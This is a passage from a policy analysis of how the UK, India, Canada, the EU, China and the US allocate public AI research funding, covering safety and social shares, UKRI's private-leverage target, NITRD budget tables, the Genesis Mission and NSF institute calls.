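Most of these are things AI research needs, such as skilled people and computers, and none is an application area. Health, climate, food and energy appear as examples under adoption, where UKRI wants AI to make public systems more resilient. Safety research comes under responsible AI, alongside fairness, regulation, public trust and technical standards. In the foreword, Deane also lists alignment and malicious use among the issues UKRI has to understand.

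The framework gives no funding amounts for the six areas. The OECD's entry on the framework mentions up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for an upgrade, both under infrastructure. UKRI wrote in February that it would "shortly publish a delivery plan".

UKRI's July delivery plan (UKRI, 2026) covers the whole organization for one year. It lists actions under each of the six areas but does not divide the AI money among them, and UKRI has published no separate AI plan that does. Elsewhere the plan gives specific amounts, such as £59 million for a materials programme, £52 million for centres that help companies adopt robots and £15 million for offshore wind. UKRI had only just appointed directors for its priority programmes, and they were still completing their investment plans. Programme boards of UKRI staff, government officials and independent experts will oversee the balance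 of each portfolio, so they will probably make the choice between, for example, safety research and business adoption.

The planned actions and first awards give some idea of the balance between technology development and responsible AI. Under technology development, UKRI is funding new laboratories for fundamental AI research. SES, a consortium of English universities, puts the investment at £60 million in *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research* and names University College London as the leader of one laboratory. Under responsible AI, the year's plan consists of training for small companies, studies to inform international standards, and partnerships abroad.

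Safety research can also be funded under other headings. The first call in UKRI's new AI programme offers up to £10 million over two years for research on explainable AI, which tries to show why a system produces an output. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* lists suitable topics, including mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, and ways to measure how far users can trust an output. Both are standard topics in AI safety research, although UKRI also justifies the call by citing the new markets that explainable systems could open. The call excludes projects that are mainly social science, law, policy or ethics. The £10 million is 0.6% of the four-year AI line, but this is a poor estimate of the share spent on safety because UKRI hopes to issue more calls and may support safety research in other ways.

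Other parts of the British government have set their own priorities for AI. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* directs up to £137 million chiefly to advanced materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technology. This is part of £2 billion of government investment in AI between 2026 and 2030. In August 2026 the government also opened a competition for start-ups that want to use AI to improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). The competition has a social purpose, but the money goes through companies, so it could count as either social or commercial spending.

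The largest recent change in funding for AI safety came from the Treasury, not UKRI. Four days before the October 2026 Budget, ministers announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. If the institute spends all of it by 2030, its four-year budget will be £360 million, 50% more than planned. The same announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), includes larger sums for protective uses: £165 million to detect and counter biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts the whole package at more than £600 million. In Britain, then, one ministerial decision can change an area's funding more than a year of planning at the research council.

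### The target of £3 for every £1

UKRI wants its priority programmes to attract an average of at least £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money. The target applies to the priorities and companies buckets, including their facilities, and UKRI will work towards it over at least five years. Applicants must state at the outset how much private investment they expect, and UKRI then tracks whether it arrives. UKRI counts the money that partners pledge when it awards the grant and the funding, including venture capital, that a project or its spin-out company may later raise.

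Private investors usually want to know who will pay for the finished product. A medical imaging team can name hospitals as customers, so a manufacturer may contribute engineers and a venture fund may buy shares. A team that forecasts floods for poor districts has no such customers, so its funding application will show little or no private investment unless a company has another reason to take part.

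The target is an average, so UKRI can fund the flood team as long as other projects bring in more. If a share *f* of the public money goes to projects that attract no private investment, then each public pound in the remaining projects has to attract

3 / (1 − *f*)

pounds. With a tenth of the money in such projects, the others need £3.33 for each public pound. With a quarter they need £4, and with half they need £6. A programme director who is struggling to reach the target therefore has a reason to keep *f* small. UKRI's priority programmes only started in 2026, so it is too early to know whether directors behave this way.

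UKRI has exempted curiosity-driven research from the target and set a lower one for new doctoral studentships in priority areas, where it wants £1.25 from partners for each £1 of its own. Under the call on explainable AI, applicants need not produce a new model or a spin-out within two years. But ministers have applied the three-to-one ratio to the R&D Missions Accelerator Programme, which funds research on social issues such as knife crime, violence against women and girls, and young children's learning at home. Liz Kendall, then science secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the programme aimed to attract £1.5 billion of private spending for £500 million of public investment (Kendall (2025)). Private investors seem unlikely to fund research on knife crime at that ratio.

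UKRI seeks private money for several reasons. In its five-year strategy, UKRI notes that its £9 billion a year is small beside the private capital that could go into British companies. Britain starts many science-based companies, but too many of them move abroad or fail to grow, and UKRI thinks better access to capital would keep more of the jobs and profits in the country. UKRI also learns about promising research before most investors do, so its technical checks can give them confidence. Once private investors take over a project, UKRI can withdraw and spend its money elsewhere.

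These are good reasons for helping a company with a sound product that cannot raise money. Such companies exist, and UKRI tries to find them. One of its criteria for business support is that the company must have a need the market alone will not meet, which is close to a test of additionality. But the leverage target could push UKRI towards companies that investors already want. None of UKRI's reasons applies to research that will never have paying customers.

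DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending leads on average to £2 of private research spending and £8 of net benefits in the long run. The £2 cannot serve as a baseline for the £3 target because it counts only research spending, whereas UKRI will count many kinds of investment, including venture capital that a company may spend on sales staff. Kendall's letter also cites a finding that in the six years after a company's first research grant, its employment rises by 21% and its turnover by 23% relative to similar companies without support. This comparison makes the finding better evidence of additionality than a leverage ratio, although the companies that win grants may have had better prospects in ways the comparison misses. The finding also measures only the company's growth, not the benefit to anyone else.

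Ministers' measures of success reflect the same preference. For priority areas such as life sciences and digital technology, Kendall listed business research spending, investment flows, spin-outs, trends in capital markets and the activity of UKRI's innovation agency. A flood forecasting system that saved hundreds of lives in another country would barely affect these measures. Kendall added that the exact measures would depend on each programme's objectives, so officials could choose more suitable ones for a humanitarian programme if there were one.

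### India, Canada, the European Union and China

India's official figures are more detailed than Britain's. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, or about $1.25 billion (a crore is ten million rupees). The government divided the money among seven pillars and set aside a small sum for administration.

| IndiaAI Mission pillar | Outlay (₹ crore) | Share |
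|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, mainly for Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety pillar gets ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years, and computing gets more than 220 times as much. The ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because computing hardware is expensive and safety researchers can use the same machines. Even so, the safety budget will pay for only a few research teams. The government has begun to use it, choosing eight projects in 2024 on subjects such as reducing bias and removing the influence of some training data from a model.

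The applications pillar comes closest to a social share. It supports AI for health care, farming, disaster management, public administration and people with learning disabilities. Because India has many poor farmers and patients, more of this work may count as humanitarian than similar work would in Britain, but the pillar's 6.6% share also includes ordinary public services. All the shares are based on approved outlays, and actual spending began slowly. For 2024–25, the finance ministry budgeted ₹551.75 crore for the whole mission and later reduced its estimate to ₹173 crore.

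Canada's government promised C$2.4 billion for AI in its 2024 budget. Of this, C$2 billion (83%) was for computing, C$200 million was for start-ups, and C$100 million was to help small and medium-sized companies use AI. The package also included C$50 million (about 2%) for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute and the same amount to retrain workers whose jobs AI might affect. Another C$5.1 million was for an AI and data commissioner to enforce a planned law, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

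The promised safety institute opened in November 2024. Its C$50 million is a five-year budget, not the amount it has spent. The package has no separate amount for humanitarian uses. Some of the start-up money was for health care, farming and clean technology, but it went to companies that planned to sell their products.

In October 2025 the European Commission published its Apply AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through the public sector and about ten industrial sectors, including health, energy, farming, defence, and climate and the environment. The Commission put the funding at about €1 billion, but most of it comes from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, so the strategy changes the emphasis of research spending more than it increases the total. The Commission gave no amount for safety or social uses.

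Horizon Europe has a detailed budget, but AI is not one of its main headings. When the programme began in 2021, with €95.5 billion for seven years, the Union allocated about €15.3 billion to digital technology, industry and space, €8.2 billion to health and €9 billion to food, farming and the environment. AI projects can win money under any of these headings. Safety appears in individual calls, such as those on trustworthy or explainable systems, so finding safety's share of the budget would mean classifying the grants one by one. The Commission announced in 2025 that it aimed to raise Horizon Europe's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year, but that target does not show how much the programme actually grants.

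China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines in August 2025. They call for AI in science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with safety as one of the supporting conditions. The main targets are for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines have no budget. Ministries, provinces and state investment funds pay for the work, and one national fund for the AI industry, set up in January 2025, has about ¥60 billion. The share of the initiative's funding that goes to safety or social uses cannot be calculated.

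| Strategy | Safety share | Social share | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's AI line | Not published | Not published | Four-year plan |
| IndiaAI Mission | 0.2% | 6.6% for applications, including public services | Approved outlay |
| Canada's 2024 AI package | 2% | 2% for retraining workers | Budget promise |
| Apply AI, European Union | Not published | Not published | Mostly existing programme money |
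| AI Plus, China | Not published | Not published | Guidelines without a budget |

Including the AI Security Institute, which lies outside UKRI, would greatly change Britain's figures in this table. The institute's original £240 million would be 13% of the combined £1,824 million, several times Canada's share. Part of that money pays for testing models on the government's behalf, so the share for research is lower. Even so, a country's safety share depends heavily on where its government keeps the safety budget. Britain funds safety through a separate institution, whereas India budgets for it alongside a very large computer purchase, which would make almost any research programme look small.

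## How the US federal budget divides AI research among agencies

The United States has no single budget for AI research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), it has no central source of money for research of any kind. Mission agencies pay for most federal research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund AI for medicine, the Energy Department funds it for reactors, materials and nuclear weapons, and the armed forces fund it for military uses.

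Dividing the budget among agencies therefore amounts to choosing which applications to fund. The main exception is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports all the non-medical sciences and engineering.

### From the White House to the laboratory

Two White House offices begin the yearly process by sending every agency a memo on research priorities. One office advises the president on science and the other, the Office of Management and Budget, prepares the president's budget. The memo usually comes out in August, when agencies are preparing their budget proposals, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. Agencies can tell from the memo which proposals the budget office is likely to favour, though the memo itself provides no money.

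The White House (2025) memo for fiscal year 2027, issued in September 2025, has five priorities. The first, leadership in emerging technologies, includes AI and quantum science. The other four are energy, national security, health and biotechnology, and space. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the next memo, is dated 21 July 2026 and covers fiscal year 2028. That year begins in October 2027, so the memo's priorities will take more than 14 months to affect regular budgets, and AI may have changed a good deal by then.

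America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, also guides the agencies. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. None of them is an application area, so they give an agency no basis for choosing between cancer research and crop research. Agencies do use the plan to justify their funding requests, as the national standards institute did when it asked for more money to evaluate AI systems. In June 2026 the House science committee approved several bills that would write parts of the plan into law or support them, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

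Each agency drafts its own research budget. The Office of Management and Budget revises the draft and includes it in the president's request to Congress, which may ignore it. NSF's money comes through the spending bill for commerce, justice and science, and the Energy Department's through the one for energy and water, so lawmakers have few opportunities to compare one agency's AI research with another's.

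After Congress has acted, agencies may still spend the money slowly or not at all. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. He replied that he did not know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Three months earlier, President Trump had dismissed all 22 members of the board that sets NSF's policy and approves its major awards.

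### Adding up the AI money

The official figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a report to Congress on federal computing research, usually known as the NITRD supplement. One set of tables covers programmes mainly about AI, and a separate table covers the AI part of other computing programmes, such as those on robotics, cybersecurity or large medical datasets. The amounts do not overlap, so they can be added together.

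| Fiscal year | Mainly AI ($ million) | AI within other programmes ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025, estimated | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026, requested | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The 2024 total is well above the figure of close to $3 billion a year that Acemoglu and colleagues used, and about $1 billion below Stanford HAI's count of federal awards.

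In 2024, NIH spent $1,270.1 million on AI, or 32% of the total. Of this, $290.3 million went to programmes mainly about AI and $979.8 million to AI within other programmes.

| Agency | 2024, actual ($ million) | 2025, estimated ($ million) | 2026, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 (32%) | 1,265 (30%) | 748 (27%) |
| NSF | 825 (21%) | 890 (21%) | 517 (18%) |
| Defence, including DARPA | 806 (21%) | 855 (20%) | 636 (23%) |
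| Energy, including its nuclear security agency | 468 (12%) | 646 (15%) | 531 (19%) |
| All others | 543 (14%) | 536 (13%) | 391 (14%) |

DARPA is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The "others" include several more health agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. With these included, health agencies had 40% of the money in 2024 and would have had 31% under the 2026 request. The Agriculture Department had about 3% in both years.

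Without the second kind of programme, NIH would have only 13% of the 2024 money and defence would lead with 30%, because NIH does most of its AI research within programmes on medical data and computing. Looking only at the AI column therefore suggests that the government puts defence far ahead of medicine.

NIH's figures for the later years also look like projections. AI makes up 40.3% of its spending on large-scale data in all three years, and AI's share of its other programmes hardly changes. NIH seems to have applied its 2024 percentages to the later budgets. If so, readers cannot tell from the tables whether its researchers are turning to AI.

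Defence's share rises between 2024 and the 2026 request even though its amount falls by 21%, because total funding falls by more. Of the four largest funders, only the Energy Department would have received more under the request than in 2024, and it would still have received less than in 2025.

AI for medicine lost share mainly because the White House wanted to spend less on medical research in general. The president's request would have cut both NIH research as a whole and NIH's AI research by 41% from the 2025 level. That match may partly result from NIH's fixed percentages, but the explanation holds either way. The request would have cut the Energy Department's research by 16% and its AI research by 18%. Only NSF clearly tried to protect AI, with a proposed cut of 42%, compared with 55% for its research as a whole.

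### What Congress did with the request

The 2026 column shows only the president's May 2025 request. Congress had already rejected most of the proposed cuts when the supplement came out a year later.

| Agency | Change from 2025 in the president's request | Change from 2025 enacted by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | −41% | +1% |
| NSF | −55% | −3% |
| Energy Department | −16% | −0.4% |
| NASA | −34% | −2% |
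| Defense Department | +23% | +3% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The request column covers research and includes one-off money, including $37.1 billion for defence. Without that money, the defence figure would have fallen by 18%. The enacted column covers only regular appropriations and, for the Energy Department, only selected research activities. Even so, Congress gave civilian science far more than the president had requested, with $19.6 billion more for NIH and more than twice the requested amount for NSF.

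Congress did not enact a total for AI, so final figures for the 2026 column are not yet available. A rough estimate for the 2026 total is $4.2 billion, with 30% for NIH and 15% for the Energy Department, almost the same as in 2025. This assumes that each agency's AI spending changes in line with its enacted budget and that AI spending at the smaller agencies stays level. The real figures will differ, since agencies can move money towards AI within their budgets and may not spend everything Congress provided.

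In April 2026 the administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget, requesting $4.0 billion for fiscal year 2027, 55% less than Congress had provided for 2026. The request includes $655.2 million for AI, about as much as for biotechnology, quantum science and advanced materials and manufacturing combined. This is less than AI would have received in NSF's 2025 plan, but it is about a sixth of the agency's much smaller proposed budget. NSF estimated that the share of applications it could fund would fall from 18% to 7%.

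The pattern is similar at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its total budget would fall by more than half, mostly because one-off projects and a programme for small manufacturers would end. Its AI funding would rise from $56 million to $73 million, including $27 million for the government's centre for testing advanced models, while its quantum and biotechnology work would shrink. The administration wants AI to have a larger share of a smaller budget at both agencies, and if Congress agreed, much of the cuts would fall on other sciences.

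### What the tables leave out

The defence figures omit most military AI development because they come mainly from research organizations, such as DARPA and the army and air force laboratories. They largely exclude the AI that contractors build into aircraft, drones and command systems. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency both belong to the NITRD programme, but the supplement does not list either among the bodies whose spending it counts.

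The supplement also appears to omit a great deal of AI spending. It lists a Defense Department AI request of $636 million, or 0.6% of the $112.9 billion requested for all the department's research and development. A department that used AI widely in its new weapons would probably spend more. The 23% share for defence therefore covers only AI research in the narrow sense, and the military share of all federal AI development must be higher, perhaps much higher.

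The tables also have no line for AI safety research. The supplement describes six areas of focus for federal AI research. One of them, the security and resilience of AI systems, covers safety topics such as interpretability and control, along with defences against attackers who manipulate models. But the supplement divides money only by agency and by type of computing research, so it doesn't show how much goes to any of the six areas or to safety research within them.

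MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reports that one of the White House priorities memos also listed interpretability, security and better ways to evaluate AI systems among its aims for AI research. Safety topics therefore have official approval, but citizens cannot check whether the budget reflects this.

Humanitarian uses are just as hard to find. None of the agencies in the tables has relief or development abroad as its main job. NIH may support an AI tool for tuberculosis, and NOAA may support better storm forecasts, but the tables include such projects in each agency's AI research without listing them separately.

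### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the largest attempt to direct federal AI research across agencies. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order required the Energy Department to build a platform that connects government supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI models. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, and the White House science office coordinates the other agencies.

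The order also set out how to choose the scientific problems. The energy secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 nationally important challenges that the mission could help solve. They had to cover fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, in line with the White House priorities memo for 2027. The president's science adviser then had to review the list and add other agencies' proposals. The order did not require anyone to estimate the social value of solving each problem, or to ask whether companies would solve it anyway.

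In February 2026 the Energy Department published 26 challenges in energy, basic science and national security. More challenges followed in July, after over 15 agencies had joined. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) describes several of them. The health department leads work on the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer and faster drug discovery. The Defense Department and the nuclear security agency want to design weapons more quickly, and six agencies are jointly working to detect biological threats and trace their source. Broadly, the list reflects which agencies take part. Chronic disease is on it because a large health department proposed to work on it. Problems that belong to no agency are left out because nobody proposes them.

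When the mission began it had no defined budget. Kratsios announced on 22 July 2026 that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Smith gives amounts for some of this:

- NSF will spend $380 million on 20 automated laboratories, more than $80 million on data infrastructure and up to $100 million on datasets for AI.
- The Defense Department expects to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027.

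The Defense Department's $1.5 billion is nearly three times NSF's contribution. Its 2027 amount alone is twice the AI research request that the supplement records for the whole department in 2026. Either the Pentagon plans a very rapid increase, or its Genesis Mission figure includes work that the supplement would leave out, or both.

Little of the $5 billion seems to be new money. Kratsios told the House science committee that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal science funding would fall in 2027. A July 2025 law, passed before the mission existed, had funded similar work, with $150 million to prepare the Energy Department's scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI in nuclear security. But an agency that pays for a Genesis project from a fixed budget has to give up other research, and the government has published no estimate of the value of the projects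 or the research they replace. The 2027 amounts depend on what Congress provides.

The Energy Department made its first selections on the day of the $5 billion announcement. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or less than 6%. Universities lead 168 of the projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organizations 4, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants faster, more safely and at lower cost. The department selected the projects for negotiation and kept the right to withdraw its selections.

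In October the department added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. That brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the administration's new name for AI. The Phase II projects include:

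- a simulation of an experimental fusion machine
- maps of underground heat for geothermal energy
- better ways to extract rare-earth metals
- microchips that can work in space
- a database of RNA structures that could help scientists design hardier crops
- faster calculations in particle physics

On the same day, the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

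These awards suit an energy and physics agency, but some of the projects need public money more than others. Companies have little reason to pay for particle physics, so much of that work probably would not happen without public funding. The fusion simulation belongs to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company that hopes to sell electricity and can raise money from investors, so it may be much less dependent on public funding.

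Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium that supports the mission, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026). The credits may be worth much less than the same amount in cash, because their value depends on the prices the companies charge and on how many credits researchers use. Researchers can use them to run a model, but not to pay a field team or buy a microscope, so they are most useful to projects that already have plenty of data.

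## How calls, review panels and programme directors choose projects

Most agencies that fund AI research publish a call for proposals and ask outside experts to judge the applications. A few, such as DARPA in the United States and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in Britain, let a programme director choose a problem and then the teams to work on it. A director can decide faster than a panel and change course within days, but much then depends on one person's judgement instead of many people's.

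### How an NSF call works

NSF's National AI Research Institutes are partnerships of universities and other organizations, each studying one theme. An institute typically gets $16 million to $20 million over four or five years. NSF issued its latest call for new institutes in August 2023, with three themes: astronomy, materials, and "strengthening AI", which meant making AI systems more reliable.

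NSF's staff write the calls. For the astronomy and materials themes, NSF named contacts from the relevant science division and from computer science. It told applicants to the materials theme that the best proposals would advance fields its materials division already supports. A problem that belongs to no division therefore has nobody to propose it as a theme. The Genesis Mission's challenges similarly came from the agencies that took part.

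How NSF divides its AI money among its directorates also affects which calls it can fund. For 2026 it requested $285 million for AI in its computer science directorate, down from $342 million in 2024, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The request would have raised AI funding in biology from $20 million to $50 million and in the geosciences from $2 million to $24 million. Such a shift lets biologists and earth scientists at NSF fund AI calls they could not afford before.

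Eligibility rules then limit who can apply and for what. Under NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), only American universities and non-profit research organizations could lead a proposal. Each could submit at most two, and a senior researcher could join only one. NSF could return any proposal outside the $16 million to $20 million range without review, which ruled out a small team that needed $500,000 to improve flood warnings. Rules on subject matter can be just as strict. The 2020 call had a biology theme, but NSF refused to review proposals about human disease, which is mainly NIH's responsibility.

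Reviewers then score the proposals. NSF judges every proposal on its "intellectual merit", meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its "broader impacts", meaning its potential to benefit society. For the institutes, NSF added three more criteria: advances in basic AI methods, research inspired by a practical use, and lasting effects such as training and partnerships. It wanted work that goes beyond applying known techniques, so a team that could save many lives with an existing forecasting model would probably lose to one with a new model and a less urgent use for it.

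The broader impacts criterion is too wide to reliably correct for this. It covers public well-being, national security, economic competitiveness, science education and wider participation in science, and applicants can also satisfy it through activities that accompany the research. An astronomer who runs workshops for schools and an engineer who improves flood warnings can both score well without anyone having to decide which benefit is larger.

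Reviewers also find the broader impacts criterion harder to use than intellectual merit. In a survey reported in the National Science Board's *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 96% of respondents considered intellectual merit clear, compared with 53% for broader impacts. NSF's rules require full consideration of both criteria, but 61% of the staff who answered a survey give more weight to intellectual merit (National Science Board, 2026).

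The panel's ranking is only advice. An NSF programme officer reads the reviews and recommends which proposals to fund, a division director approves or rejects the recommendation, and a grants officer commits the money. Staff can therefore balance the portfolio, for example by funding the first good proposal on one subject instead of the fourth on another.

NSF has recently given its programme officers more freedom. Since December 2025, proposals have needed two outside reviews instead of three, and panels have been optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. In an internal memo, NSF attributed the changes to a 43-day government shutdown, a backlog of proposals and a much smaller workforce. It has kept its two review criteria.

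Political appointees have also gained influence. The White House's August 2025 executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, required each agency head to name a senior appointee to set up a review of whether new calls and discretionary grants fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that peer review may continue but will no longer decide the outcome. Peer review never formally decided the outcome at NSF, so the main change there is that an appointee can now overrule the scientific staff or stop a call before anyone applies.

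### Who shares the cost of the AI institutes

In 2020 NSF invited companies to share the cost of some of its AI research institutes, and each company's money went to a particular theme, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020). The consulting firm Accenture supported AI for learning, including retraining adult workers. Amazon and Google supported research on how people and AI systems work together. The chipmaker Intel supported optimization, the search for the best solution among a vast number of possibilities. NSF put automated chip design first among the possible uses of that research, and required each optimization institute to include some work on designing or managing computer systems, software or hardware.

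In return, institutes had to give the companies that sponsored them a free, worldwide licence to use any resulting inventions. A sponsor could also send its own researchers to work at an institute that agreed to have them. NSF made the final choice of winners and did not let companies attend the reviews, although they could see the leading proposals afterwards and comment on them.

It is unclear whether NSF designed the optimization theme for Intel or Intel chose a theme that already suited it. NSF wrote only that the companies had "indicated an interest in the themes". Either way, a partner's money makes a theme cheaper for NSF. The Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and basic science, agreed to pay half the cost of up to two astronomy institutes. NSF would therefore pay $10 million for each $20 million institute, half what it would pay for one on a subject with no sponsor.

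The network had 29 institutes after the latest round. In the table, the funding details for the first 25 come from NSTC's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), and those for the four newest come from the network's website, AI Institutes. The grouping by subject is approximate.

| Main subject | Institutes | Partners that paid for some or all of them |
|---|---|---|
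| Farming, food and forestry | 5 | Agriculture Department |
| Education | 5 | Education Department, Accenture |
| Physics, chemistry, materials and astronomy | 5 | Simons Foundation, Intel |
| AI methods, optimization, engineering and brain science | 5 | Intel, Homeland Security, Defense Department |
| Computer networks and infrastructure | 3 | Homeland Security |
| Weather, disasters and public health | 2 | None |
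| AI assistants and care for older people | 2 | Amazon, Google, Capital One |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | Homeland Security, IBM |
| Trustworthy AI in law and society | 1 | National standards institute |

NSF paid for only eight of the 29 institutes without a partner. The Agriculture Department paid for all five farming institutes, so farming has 17% of the institutes, although the department accounts for only about 3% of federal AI research. Medicine receives more federal AI money than any other civilian field, but no institute has clinical medicine as its main subject and NIH is not among the partners. This makes the list of institutes a poor guide to national need, but it does not mean that medicine is neglected, because NIH has its own programmes.

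Partners can also reduce their support. Federal agencies put an estimated $118.5 million into the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024. The Agriculture Department's contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million, which accounted for about two-thirds of the decline.

The "strengthening AI" theme of 2023 was the closest to AI safety research. Applicants had to plan advances in how well systems understand the concepts they use, respond to correction, and match human intentions (known as alignment). NSF also suggested uses such as reducing hunger and coordinating humanitarian aid. It planned at least two awards under the theme.

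In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with money from the bank Capital One and from Intel (AI Institutes, *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO*, 2025). Three were existing institutes that received new funding. The two new ones were a materials institute led by Cornell University and an institute at Brown University that studies AI assistants. Capital One, which had promised money for the "strengthening AI" theme, is helping to fund the Brown institute. The theme therefore seems to have produced one new institute, almost two years after the call.

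NSF has no open call for new institutes. Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, reports in *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026) that NSF has extended an optimization institute with $20 million and a physics institute with about $24.9 million. NSF did not renew the institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography, which was spending its remaining money and preparing to close in September 2026. Without new competitions, the themes chosen between 2019 and 2023 will continue to shape the programme.

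### How other federal calls deal with AI

A call can also impose conditions on the winners. In 2023 the US housing department gave local housing officials grants to fight crime, and some bought cameras with facial recognition and used them to watch their tenants. When members of Congress complained, the department found that nobody had broken a rule, because the grant terms did not mention such uses. It banned automated surveillance in later grants.

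Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, examined how often agencies plan ahead for AI. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity, the formal name for federal calls, that agencies posted on Grants.gov between 2009 and 2024. They searched these for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and got 633 matches. They then read the matches and kept the 407 notices that were relevant.

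| What the notice did | Notices |
|---|---|
| Paid for research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| Suggested AI as a tool for some other goal | 109 |
| Paid for AI education and training | 108 |
| Paid for making or using an AI tool | 60 |
| Encouraged work with AI companies | 6 |

The second row is easy to miss in budget data. In one notice, the housing department proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. Official summaries and spending records often do not mention AI in such cases, so totals based on them are probably too low. The 407 notices cannot be used to calculate total funding, because one notice can lead to many grants or none.

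Only nine of the 407, or about 2%, had review criteria or conditions specifically for AI. The health department asked applicants to show that they knew the government's principles for safe AI. The Justice Department's research institute required developers of tools to combat human trafficking to submit prototypes for outside auditing. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning for a project on water pollution. Some of these requirements had little to do with safety. The Library of Congress, for example, barred grantees from using generative AI to write educational materials.

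Bateyko and Levy also found 25 notices in areas such as policing, education and health care, where government rules would normally require extra checks if an agency bought a similar AI system itself. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration extended those rules to grants.

The evidence is weakest for research. Many agencies post their full calls elsewhere, so NSF and NIH are missing from the data, and Bateyko and Levy deliberately left out defence and intelligence agencies. NIH, NSF and the Defense Department together provided about three-quarters of federal AI research money in 2024. At least one of the missing calls had an AI-specific requirement, a rigorous plan for evaluating alignment under NSF's "strengthening AI" theme. The finding is strong, though, for grants to local governments and public services. It matters for safety because agencies could pay for testing through conditions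 on ordinary grants, without a separate safety budget, but very rarely do.

### Why responsive funding favours large fields

When applicants choose the topics, the number of applicants largely determines how many grants each field receives. If field *i* has *n*ᵢ applicants and a share *r* of them succeed, then

grants*ᵢ* = *r* × *n*ᵢ

Suppose that 1,000 researchers apply for grants in medical imaging and 100 in disaster response, and that reviewers find the two groups equally good. Suppose also that each grant pays to train one new researcher, who applies in the next round.

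| | Medical imaging | Disaster response |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 100 |
| Grants at a 20% success rate | 200 | 20 |
| Applicants in the next round | 1,200 | 120 |
| Grants in the next round | 240 | 24 |

Imaging gets ten times as many grants as disaster projects in both rounds, and the gap grows from 180 grants to 216. The reviewers have treated every applicant fairly, and nobody has decided that imaging deserves ten times as much. Even if the funder accepted all 100 disaster proposals in the first round, imaging would still have twice as many grants.

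A field's size is some evidence of its promise. Researchers know their subjects, and many may have chosen imaging because it has more problems they can solve. But they also go where there are jobs, data and past grants, and Hopenhayn and Squintani's model predicts that too many will choose the most attractive problems.

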